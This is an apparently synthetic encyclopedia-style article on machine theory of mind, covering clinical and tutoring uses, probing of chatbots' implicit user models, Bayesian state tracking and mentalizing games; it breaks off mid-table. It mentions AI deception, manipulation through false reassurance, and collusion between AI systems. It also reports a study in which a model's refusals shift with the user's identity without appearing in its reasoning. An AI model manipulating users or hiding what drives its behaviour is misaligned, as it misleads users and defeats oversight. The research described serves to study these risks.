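# Machine theory of mind in psychiatry and education: uses, manipulation, over-trust and assurance

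## What does it mean for a machine to model a user's mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A teacher uses it to guess what a pupil frowning at a fraction has misunderstood, and a nurse uses it to decide whether to believe a patient who says "I'm fine". Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give computers some version of this ability. Psychiatrists have proposed such systems for measuring mental disorders and supporting treatment, and educators have proposed them for tutoring. A system that can guess what a person feels or believes can also use the guess to mislead that person, and people can trust it more than its guesses deserve. Researchers have studied these harms as well as the uses.

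### Theory of mind and mentalizing

Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in a paper about a chimpanzee named Sarah. They called the ability to infer mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly, and because inferring them helps predict what others will do. Sarah watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high or lay outside a cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but they conceded that this experiment could not prove it. She might have seen similar situations before and picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence, and critics now raise much the same doubt about machines.

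The false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, requires a harder skill, which is predicting what someone will do from a belief you know is false. In the best-known version, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, where Sally believes the marble still is. A child who answers from her own knowledge names the box and fails. Most children pass from about the age of four. The test entered psychiatry in 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that 80% of the autistic children they tested failed it. Later studies did not reliably reproduce that result, which is a reason for caution about drawing clinical conclusions from any single test of this kind.

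Clinicians and neuroscientists more often speak of mentalizing, which means using theory of mind on oneself or others. Psychoanalysts began using the word in the 1970s. Brain researchers and developmental psychologists adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s and used it interchangeably with theory of mind, according to *Hypermentalizing*, a paper on a self-report questionnaire. Some clinicians distinguish the two. In *Validation of the english version of the Multidimensional Mentalizing Questionnaire (MMQ)*, mentalizing mainly concerns thoughts and feelings in moments of emotional arousal, while theory of mind concerns beliefs and intentions. The difference matters for treatment because a patient may pass the false-belief test about Sally's marble and still misread a partner's silence during a quarrel. The MMQ paper also links poor mentalizing to borderline personality disorder.

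### Three things called AI theory of mind

Researchers use "AI theory of mind" to mean success on psychological tests, a model of a person that designers build into a program, or information about the user that a language model picks up without being asked. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Test results have had the most publicity. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, passed classic theory-of-mind tests without being trained for them. Critics replied that the tests and their answers are common in the text from which the models learn, so the models may pass by recalling the answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that such results show that a model can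 predict behaviour but show nothing about genuine mental states. They argue that researchers should study the person and the system together instead of testing the system alone.

In a clinic or classroom, whether a machine uses what it infers about a person matters more than whether it has a mind. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used short stories with two-option questions to test separately whether models could identify a character's mental state and predict what the character would do next. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the action only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers added a reminder of the mental state to the prompt, its accuracy at predicting actions rose to 63.2%. Llama-3.1-8B is an old model, so the size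 of its gap is weak evidence about current systems, but the result shows that a model can recognise a mental state and still fail to act on it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a related failure in which most of the language models in its tests did not adapt their replies properly even when the prompt stated the user's psychological state.

A model that designers build by hand avoids some of this uncertainty, because anyone can open the program and read its estimate. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys several families of these models. Belief-desire-intention programs represent an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Inverse planning infers which beliefs and goals would make the observed actions sensible. For example, a pupil who writes 35 as the answer to 42 minus 17 may have been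 careless, or may believe that the smaller digit is always subtracted from the larger in each column. A program can detect this rule, by testing it against the pupil's next answers, only if the rule is already on its list.

Language models form a picture of the user that no designer specified. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, extracted data on the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open chatbot. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a neural network's internal activity. They called what they found a "user model", a term that covers whatever a system stores or computes about its user, including guesses about the user's state of mind.

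Such a picture can shape the conversation even when it is wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that what matters is who the model takes the user to be, regardless of who the user is. They found a way to overwrite this estimate inside the network. In their illustration, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low shifts the travel recommendations towards cheaper options. More seriously, when they changed the user's inferred intent but left a harmful request unchanged, the model's refusals also changed.

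However, a high probe score does not by itself establish that a network has inferred anything about its user. The words a person types already contain a good deal of information about age or schooling, and a probe may recover only that. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach alone. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one about user demographics, and found that some of the claims held and that the text itself largely explained others. The intervention by Holmov and colleagues is better evidence, because they altered the estimate and then observed a change in behaviour.

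### From a remark to a reply

Every system that acts on a user's state of mind repeats the same cycle. It observes what the person does, estimates the mental state behind it, chooses an action, and observes the response, which informs the next estimate. Cuzzolin, who argues that the field had never formally defined its subject, defines the estimation step as two mappings. The first takes an agent *a* in an environment *e* and returns a model of that agent, *f*(*a*, *e*) = *m*. The second is the model itself, which takes the environment and returns a set of "insights", *m*(*e*) = *o*, such as the agent's intention, emotional state or likely next decision. The mapping *f* has to keep changing as evidence comes in, because people build their understanding of others over years and a machine that stopped learning would fall behind.

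Nobody can look a mental state up, so the estimate is a matter of probability. The mainstream approach uses Bayes' rule:

P(state | behaviour) = P(behaviour | state) × P(state) ÷ P(behaviour)

P(state) is the prior, the probability the system gave to the mental state before the person did anything. P(behaviour | state) is the likelihood, the probability that someone in that state would behave this way. P(behaviour) is the overall probability of the behaviour across all the states the system considers. The result is the posterior, the revised probability of the state.

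Suppose a user who has been reading about a herbal sleep remedy asks a chatbot, "are you sure it's harmless?" The user may want reassurance (prior probability 0.3) or facts (0.7). Suppose also that a person who wants reassurance would ask this question with probability 0.6, and a person who wants facts with probability 0.2. The overall probability of the question is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.32. People who want reassurance account for 0.18 of that, so the probability that this user wants reassurance rises from 0.3 to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.56, which makes it the more likely explanation.

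To choose a reply, the system also needs a value for each reply in each state. The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected value of a reply is the sum of its values across the states, each weighted by the probability of that state.

| Reply | Value if the user wants reassurance | Value if the user wants facts | Expected value before the question | Expected value after the question |
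|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's harmless" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Full list of known side effects | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Main facts, put calmly | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Before the question, the full list is the best choice. Afterwards, the calm summary is best, because it serves either kind of user tolerably and the system can hardly tell which kind it has. The system could also ask. Cuzzolin counts asking among the principles of a machine theory of mind and gives the example of a friend who taps on the table and may be bored or worried; a cautious question would settle which. If asking resolved the doubt completely, the next reply would be worth 1, so asking is worthwhile as long as the user's time and annoyance subtract less than 0.35 from that value.

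The next message starts another round, with 0.56 as the new prior probability that the user wants reassurance. Suppose the user asks what the remedy does to the kidneys, a question five times as likely from someone who wants facts (0.5 against 0.1). The probability of wanting reassurance drops to 0.20, and the full list is again the best reply. If the user instead writes "please just tell me it's fine", with likelihoods of 0.5 for reassurance and 0.05 for facts, the probability rises to 0.93 and the bare "yes" becomes the best reply. The user who seems most worried then gets the least informative reply, regardless of whether the remedy is harmless. A designer can correct this by giving false reassurance a large negative value. If the values represent only the user's approval, that correction is missing, and an accurate estimate of what the user wants becomes a means of manipulating them.

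Bayes' rule describes how a careful estimator would weigh the evidence, though language models do not fill in a table like this one before they answer. The rule makes explicit the system's assumptions about how people behave and its definition of a good outcome, two choices that are easy to overlook in a chatbot.

### Where the proposals came from

In *Knowing me, knowing you*, an editorial in *Psychological Medicine*, Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) made the case for machine theory of mind to psychiatrists. They opened with the example of children walking to school who spot an ice cream van on the other side of the road and decide to run across. A car that extrapolates from the children's past movement will not predict this, but a driver who knows what children want might. From this they argued that machines sharing a world with people must take account of "hot" cognition, which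 is thinking affected by emotion and social life, and that AI had so far concentrated on the "cold" kind.

Cuzzolin and colleagues expected medicine to benefit from machines with some theory of mind, which could help in dealings with people who have Alzheimer's disease, depression, autism or schizophrenia, and could make psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness more effective. Their editorial offered little direct evidence for this. It cited home robots that had improved the maths and social skills of autistic children, but those robots responded to behavioural signs of engagement, and the researchers were only planning to add responses to emotions such as confusion. Cuzzolin and colleagues judged that effective robot companionship for psychiatric treatment was still out of reach.

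They were sceptical of learning from raw data alone. One neural network had learned to pass a test like Sally and Anne's, but it needed 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. A real infant would have to see about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to match that. Cuzzolin and colleagues also cited a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that no amount of behavioural data is enough to infer a person's preferences without an assumption about how rational the person is. The sleep-remedy example has the same difficulty, because a log of conversations shows how often users ask "are you sure?" but not what they were hoping to hear. Cuzzolin and colleagues therefore proposed assembling simulations of people from smaller networks, with guidance from neuroscience. Within three years, however, the systems attracting attention were language models with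 no such structure, which had learned from enormous quantities of text.

Chatbots already work as companions, therapists and teaching aids, and *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes the benefits and risks of such systems inferring users' mental states. A system that infers intentions could tell whether someone who says "help me file my tax return" wants to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work. It could also match an explanation to what a student already understands. But the same adjustment might give worse answers to people who seem less knowledgeable, or please users now in ways that work against what they want in the long run. Wrong inferences are dangerous once a system can act, for example if it takes a complaint about the boss as an instruction to send a resignation letter. Street does not expect accuracy to remove the danger, because a system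 that understands people better is also better able to deceive them. Moods also change, so a system that has adapted to a user's state one day may be poorly matched to it the next.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) catalogues the safety risks. Users could lose privacy when a model infers personal details from ordinary text, face more precisely targeted deception, or become attached to a model and trust it too much because it seems more human than it is. When AI systems deal with each other, the risks include exploitation, escalating conflict and secret collusion. Much of the catalogue is extrapolation. The cited experiments show, for instance, that language models can infer a writer's age or, under pressure, deceive a user, but they do not show that a better theory of mind makes models do more harm.

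The trust that early writers hoped for is partly the same trust that later writers fear. Cuzzolin and colleagues wrote that "there will be greater trust in AI" as people realise machines can reason like them, and they counted this as a gain. Street describes how this trust might arise. A user who thinks a chatbot has noticed her sadness has already credited it with a mind, and she may then confide in it and rely on it more. This can happen even if the chatbot's advice is poor, which would make it over-trust, meaning reliance on a system beyond what its reliability warrants.

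## How does a chatbot form a picture of its user, and how accurate is it?

A chatbot's trustworthiness depends partly on how it forms its picture of the user and how often that picture is right. An ordinary chatbot learns to make guesses about the user as a by-product of learning to predict text, and researchers have to search the network's internal activity to find those guesses. Some research systems instead keep an explicit estimate of the user, for example that a smoker is thinking about quitting but has not decided, and revise it after every message.

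### Guesses inside the network

In September 2026, Holmov and colleagues published Belief Self-Distillation, a method for finding a chatbot's implicit guesses about its user. They define a "belief" as a set of probabilities, such as 0.7 that the user went to university and 0.3 that the user did not.

To obtain these probabilities, the researchers show the model a conversation followed by a multiple-choice question about the user, such as which of six emotional states the person seems to be in. They read off the probability the model gives to each option letter rather than letting it write an answer, because a written answer might refuse or hedge. Language models can favour particular letters regardless of the question, so they repeat the question with the options in different positions and average the results. They do this for 13 attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI, and whether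 the user seems to want the truth or only confirmation.

Next they compress the beliefs into a short list of numbers. This takes two copies of the same model, neither of which changes during training. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix *A* condenses its internal activity at one layer, *h*, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

*v* = *A h*

The second copy sees the question about the user but never the conversation. Another matrix, *B*, adds the compressed numbers to that copy's own activity, *k*:

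new activity = *k* + *B v*

Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy matches the probabilities the model gave after reading the conversation. The second copy receives information about the user only through *v*, so *v* must contain the information needed to answer the questions. Probes can then read the beliefs from *v* almost as accurately as from the full internal activity.

To make the model treat a user as female instead of male, the researchers take the average *v* for users it treats as female, subtract the average for users it treats as male, and add the difference to the model's activity through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the attribute in question. The same procedure on the uncompressed activity changed 21%, and a random push of equal size changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the two other models, at 13 and 23 percentage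 points. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, they changed an average of 37% of the answers about attributes the researchers had meant to leave alone.

Many earlier studies planted a cue about the user in the prompt, such as a stated job or nationality, and trained probes to detect it. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes also work on natural conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on planted cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, and scores fell by similar amounts in the two other models. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared the probes' results on natural conversations with the model's own guesses about the users, not with facts about them. A score of 0.7 therefore means that a probe recovers the model's guesses fairly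 well, but it doesn't show whether those guesses are true.

A model's refusals depend partly on the intentions it infers in the user, and its recommendations can depend on guesses about users who say nothing about themselves. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and without implicit demographic cues in five models. The cues shifted the models' recommendations, and an internal signal correlated with the shifts at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often suppressed a cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics, so a prompt instruction is weak protection. Removing one attribute's influence without disturbing the others worked only for some models and attributes, which fits the spill-over that Holmov and colleagues found.

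### Following a state from turn to turn

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has been on a new medication for two weeks. She may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress or close to giving up, and each calls for a different reply. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, use an example like this to argue that a record of what users have said is not enough. Their system, PUMA, published in May 2026, keeps a running estimate of the user's state with the help of two models:

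- The transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each state now, given the user's state one turn ago and what the system did then.
- The observation model, *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ), gives the probability that a user in a given state would write this message.

The observation model serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The sleep-remedy calculation had no transition model, so it carried each estimate over to the next message unchanged. The transition model accounts for how the system's own reply can change the user's mind.

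Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.80 to the patient being settled on her medication and 0.20 to her wavering, and then sends her a list of side effects. Suppose also that the list makes a quarter of settled patients waver and settles a tenth of wavering ones. Before she replies, the probability that she is settled has fallen to 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.62. Her remark about the two weeks is somewhat more likely from a wavering patient (0.3) than from a settled one (0.2), so it lowers the probability to 0.52. Without the transition model, the same remark would have left the probability at 0.73, and the system would have missed most of the list's effect.

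PUMA then chooses what to do by giving each possible action *a* a score called its expected free energy, a term from theoretical neuroscience:

*G*(*a*) = E[*H*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ₊₁, *a*)] + E[−log *p*_pref(*o*ₜ₊₁)]

The first term is the uncertainty (entropy, *H*) about the user's next state that is expected to remain after the reply. The second is large when the expected reply is one the designers do not want. PUMA picks the action with the lowest total, so it tends to ask questions while uncertainty about the user is high and to pursue its goal once that uncertainty falls. The version that Luo and colleagues tested used prompted language models for these steps instead of fitted probability tables.

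Researchers tested PUMA on counselling sessions in which annotators had labelled each turn by whether the client was not considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. Over 427 turns, PUMA identified the current stage correctly 68.9% of the time and predicted the next one correctly 71.7% of the time. The accuracy of its predictions rose from 61.3% in the opening turns to 75.7% after the tenth. However, a language model with one long prompt identified the current stage correctly 66.7% of the time, so PUMA's more elaborate design added only about two points. On a second set of counselling dialogues, PUMA's accuracy was 63.9% for the current state and 53.2% for the next, compared with 60.2% and 43.0% for the better of two long-prompt versions.

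PUMA also steered 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52.0% for the best earlier system. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulator assigned each client one of the stages PUMA was designed to identify, whereas a real client may be ambivalent or in a state that is not on the list. A language model graded the quality of the counselling and gave PUMA 4.37, compared with 3.85 for the human counsellors in the reference sessions, but this difference may reflect how the model grades more than how well PUMA counsels.

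### What memory adds

An estimate of someone's state goes out of date quickly, but many of the facts that explain it remain relevant. PUMA therefore stores facts separately from this estimate, in a short-term memory for the current session and a long-term memory for preferences, goals and history across sessions. The state estimate might record that the patient is wavering, while the long-term memory records that her sister reacted badly to the same drug. When she returns a month later, the system should make a new estimate of her state, but it can still take her sister's experience into account.

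Memory can also preserve mistakes. If a chatbot notes after one bad evening that a user is anxious, it may start the next conversation from that note as though the user had said so. A good design would store each inference with the remark that prompted it, so that later evidence could overturn the inference.

A single line of stored information can change a model's behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text that the model reads, and it can keep memory files about the user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities in this way, from well-known AI researchers to ordinary Americans, and set it tasks in which the user's identity should have made no difference. The memory file held one line with the person's name and background, and Claude never opened the fuller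 file that it pointed to.

The effects were small on average. With well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it could solve hard problems fell by 1.5 percentage points. Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more often when they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. It mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials, so someone reading the reasoning would rarely have noticed the effect. Claude had learned about these famous people in training, but with an ordinary patient or pupil it would have only the conversation and the stored notes to rely on.

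### Stories and their shortcuts

Early claims about accuracy rested on the false-belief test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as psychological instruments, reports that a version of GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old. It also describes a stricter study in which the more advanced GPT-4 performed at the level of a six- or seven-year-old.

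The most careful study of that period, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human volunteers on several tests. Every model scored almost perfectly on the false-belief test, including on new versions written for the study. The GPT models failed when the stories were changed slightly, for example by making the container transparent so that everyone could see what was inside. Strachan and colleagues also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, even though critics had taken such failures as proof that the models understood nothing.

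Their faux pas test shows that a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 scored below humans and Llama 2 scored above them. Nearly all of GPT-4's wrong answers were that the story did not give enough information. It answered perfectly when the researchers asked which was more likely, so it had made the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2's success appeared to come from a tendency to answer that characters do not know things, which is correct in every faux pas story.

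These models are now obsolete. Current ones can reason at length before they answer, but this has not helped with theory of mind as reliably as it has with mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models from the same families, all released in 2024 or 2025, on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models did better on one set, worse on another, and worse in most comparisons on a third, called Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs inside each other up to four deep. On Hi-ToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest. Several reasoning models did better without the multiple-choice options, apparently because they had been picking the option that fitted best instead of working out who believed what.

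However, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found faults in Hi-ToM itself. The set contains two copies of each question, and for 55 of its 120 hardest questions, the official answers to the two copies differ. Some of the apparent harm from longer reasoning may therefore be due to marking errors. Most of the hard questions are also easier than they look. For example, a question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, but if all four watched the cake being moved, one fact answers it. The paper found that only 2.5% of the fourth-level questions require a separate event for each layer of belief.

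They wrote new questions that do require this and put them to four recent models, which had to answer directly.

| Model | One person's belief | Two nested beliefs | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 20.0% |

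With extended reasoning switched on, the models averaged 60.5% accuracy on questions about four nested beliefs, so thinking longer seems to help a great deal on these questions. In a small pilot, people answered 6.7% of them correctly, but they could not reread the story.

Few conversations in a clinic or classroom involve four nested beliefs. A tutor mainly needs to know what the pupil believes, and the models averaged 90.3% on questions about one person's belief when prompted to reason step by step. A patient talking about what her husband thinks of her involves two levels of belief, and the average on two-level questions with the same prompt was 62.0%. When You and colleagues examined two smaller models, most of the wrong answers at this level gave the inner person's own belief. This mistake is worrying in counselling because the model would report what the husband thinks when asked what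 the patient thinks he thinks.

### Games against an opponent

In tests based on stories, the model is only a spectator. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tested models as players, comparing 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two economic games played against computer algorithms.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The player does well by predicting the employer, which is played by an algorithm that accounts for the player's reactions. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned less, and DeepSeek hardly played strategically, choosing to work in 1.4% of rounds.

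The researchers then had the three weaker models predict the employer's move before making their own. All three earned more, and GPT-4.1's earnings reached the human level. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini may have earned more partly because the new prompt made them vary their moves, since the groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

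The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. Sohail and colleagues ran these tests between August and October 2025, so stronger models have appeared since. The 2,099 runs came from only a few models, and repeated runs of one model behave much more alike than different people do. The averages are therefore precise, but the findings may not apply to language models in general.

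### From opponents to users

It is easier to infer what someone is thinking in a game than in a conversation with someone who wants help. The opponent follows a fixed rule and wants only to win, and the score after each round shows whether the player guessed correctly. A person asking for help may not know what she wants, and a chatbot that guesses wrong about her may get no sign of its mistake. Li and colleagues describe a related distinction between *literal* theory of mind, predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, and *functional* theory of mind, adapting to a partner. Models that are good at the first can be poor at the second.

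Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether raising a model's scores on story tests also improves its conversations. They applied four techniques that raise these scores, two based on prompting and two on further training, to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. In simulated work with users on mathematics, physics, coding and document editing, none of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement, and one made Llama's physics answers 6.6 points worse. The techniques helped somewhat with emotional support, where GPT-4o's ratings rose on every dimension, although further training lowered Llama's ratings for safety and ethics. When 100 people talked to the models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work, and ranked anonymous replies from the different versions, the improvements were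 often too slight for them to notice. Both models are old, and a stronger model might make better use of the techniques, but the study is a reason not to assume that a model that scores higher on these tests will be a better tutor or counsellor.

Comparisons with real people's answers are rarer. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people and estimated their personalities. Its estimates had a correlation of at most 0.443 with standard questionnaire scores, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation between people. That accuracy would be useful for research on groups but is too low for decisions about one patient.

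### The missing answer key

Even the personality study compared GPT-4 with a questionnaire rather than with the truth, and there is seldom a better standard for a mental state. People's own reports are the obvious choice, but they can differ widely from what others see. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how understood, accepted or cared for people said they had felt in supportive conversations with how outside raters judged the same conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ordinary raters agreed with the participants at 0.33 and trained experts at only 0.11. A designer who treats the experts as the standard will therefore build a system that is often wrong according to its users. But the participants mostly chose the top three scores, possibly out of politeness, so a designer who relies on users' reports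 may be training the system on inflated ratings.

One way around the problem is to invent users whose minds are known. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that records each invented user's beliefs, goals and mood and updates them as the conversation proceeds. An assistant with access to these notes writes well-informed replies, and a smaller model then learns to produce similar replies without seeing the notes. The training made three models better at following users' preferences, by 27 to 41 percentage points on one test. On questions about beliefs, two of the models improved, while the third improved on one set of questions and got worse on another. Wang and colleagues describe the notes as control variables, not measurements of a real person's mind. A model trained this way learns to read simulated users, and only tests with real people can show how closely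 those users resemble them.

More data about what people do will not supply the answers either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, whose proof Cuzzolin and colleagues cited, considered an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation. They call that complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. It results from two hidden things: a reward function *R*, which states how much the person values each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses:

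π = *p*(*R*)

The observer knows a person's behaviour, π, and is trying to infer what the person wants, *R*. Any set of wants is consistent with any behaviour, because for every *R* there is some planner that produces exactly π. The simplest such planner ignores *R* and always outputs π.

A patient who skips his tablets on nine days out of ten may want to skip them and be acting perfectly rationally. He may instead want to take them but reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or he may have no preference and act from habit. Each of these explains his behaviour completely, and so does the more plausible explanation that he wants to get better but forgets.

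Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not help here. The absurd explanations are among the simplest because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, while the plausible one has to include both what the patient values and how his memory fails. Reversing both the values and the planner in the plausible explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which he wants the opposite. This part of the argument depends on how one measures simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable measure, but they do not prove it for all of them.

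Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can understand each other because they share assumptions about what counts as a lapse. They conclude that a machine needs such assumptions too, since it cannot learn them from behaviour alone. The proof still applies if the machine asks the patient, since his answer is also behaviour. But asking allows a much milder assumption, that people usually mean what they say.

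### Which users the models misread

A common assumption in systems that infer preferences is that people are rational apart from random slips, so that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person:

*P*(action) ∝ e^value

For the patient who skips his tablets nine times out of ten, this gives skipping a value ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than taking them. More observation makes the error worse, because if he keeps forgetting at the same rate for a year, the system becomes almost certain that he does not want his medicine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are systematic in this way. A system that assumes random slips will be most wrong about people whose actions depart most regularly from their own goals, including many people with addictions, depression or attention problems.

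A model's default assumptions about a user, made before it has much evidence, can also cause errors. Holmov and colleagues found that the vectors their method extracts are very similar for all users, with only about a fifth of each vector specific to the individual. They decoded the shared part as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions, although the models were highly confident only about the good intentions. This default probably reflects the conversations the researchers used. A clinic chatbot with a similar default would start by assuming that the patient is calm.

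A chatbot's errors about who a user is can affect the help that user receives. The shifts in recommendations that Yan and colleagues measured are not necessarily harmful, since cheaper travel suggestions may suit someone with little money. Zhong and colleagues came closer to measuring quality. On borderline requests, Claude gave substantive help 8.1 points more often than average when the user appeared to be Askell and 13 points less often when the user appeared to be Bender. If a model similarly favoured pupils who write like university graduates, other pupils would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

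The observation model can also mislead a system about people who express themselves unusually. Suppose a system has learned that 60% of messages from distressed people contain emotional language, compared with 10% of messages from calm people, and it starts with a probability of 0.30 that a user is distressed. One flat, factual message lowers the probability to 0.16, and a second lowers it to 0.08. These updates are sound for most users, but some people write flatly however they feel. Their messages provide almost no evidence of their mood, so the probability should have stayed close to 0.30. Reduced emotional expression is a common symptom of schizophrenia and also occurs in depression. A system tuned to the average user could therefore assign a higher probability to a patient being well because of a symptom of the illness. Cultural differences in how people express distress could have the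 same effect, and Li and colleagues count the lack of testing across cultures among the main unsolved problems of using language models to measure psychological states.

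## What can mathematical models of mentalizing tell psychiatrists about a patient?

A patient who speaks flatly may mislead a system that judges mood from words, but a psychiatrist can instead study what she does in a game played for money. Computational psychiatry, which studies mental disorders by fitting mathematical models to patients' behaviour, uses such games for measurement. The patient plays against a person or a program, much as the language models did in the inspection game. Researchers then look for the model settings, called parameters, that make her recorded moves most probable. One parameter might stand for how much she minds taking more than her share, and another for how far she thinks about what her partner is thinking. Researchers hope to use these numbers to describe her difficulty more precisely than the word "mistrustful" does, and to identify what treatment should address.

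### The repeated trust game

A standard choice is the repeated trust game, which has ten rounds and two players, an investor and a trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 points and sends any part of them, *a*, to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back as much of it as she likes, *b*. The payoffs for the round are:

investor: 20 − *a* + *b*

trustee: 3*a* − *b*

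If the investor sends 10 points, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then repays 10, each has 20. If the investor instead sends all 20, they have 60 to share.

Two selfish players who reasoned perfectly would never cooperate. The trustee would keep everything in the tenth and last round, so the investor would send nothing in that round. That would remove the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. But real investors send about half their points. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (2015), which presents an early model of the game, therefore starts from evidence that people reason about each other only to a limited depth.

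Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, extended that model to seven parameters. One of them is guilt, α, which reduces the value of a round to a player who finishes it ahead of her partner:

value = own payoff − α × (own payoff − partner's payoff)

The subtraction applies only when she is ahead. With α = 0 she cares only about her own points, and with α = 1 she gains nothing from having more than her partner. Planning depth is the number of future rounds she considers, from one to four. The level of reasoning describes how she thinks about her partner. A level-0 player learns what the partner is like but does not model the partner's reasoning about her. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and is therefore learning about her. A level-2 player assumes a level-1 partner, and so on.

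Suppose it is the ninth round, the investor has sent 10, and the trustee has 30 points. She is entirely selfish (α = 0) and plans to keep everything in the last round. At level 0, she expects the investor to send 10 again whatever she does. At level 1, she expects the investor to draw conclusions from her repayment. The predicted investments in this table are made up.

| Repayment now | Points kept now | Level 0: next investment expected | Level 0: two-round total | Level 1: next investment expected | Level 1: two-round total |
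|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | **60** | 0 | 30 |
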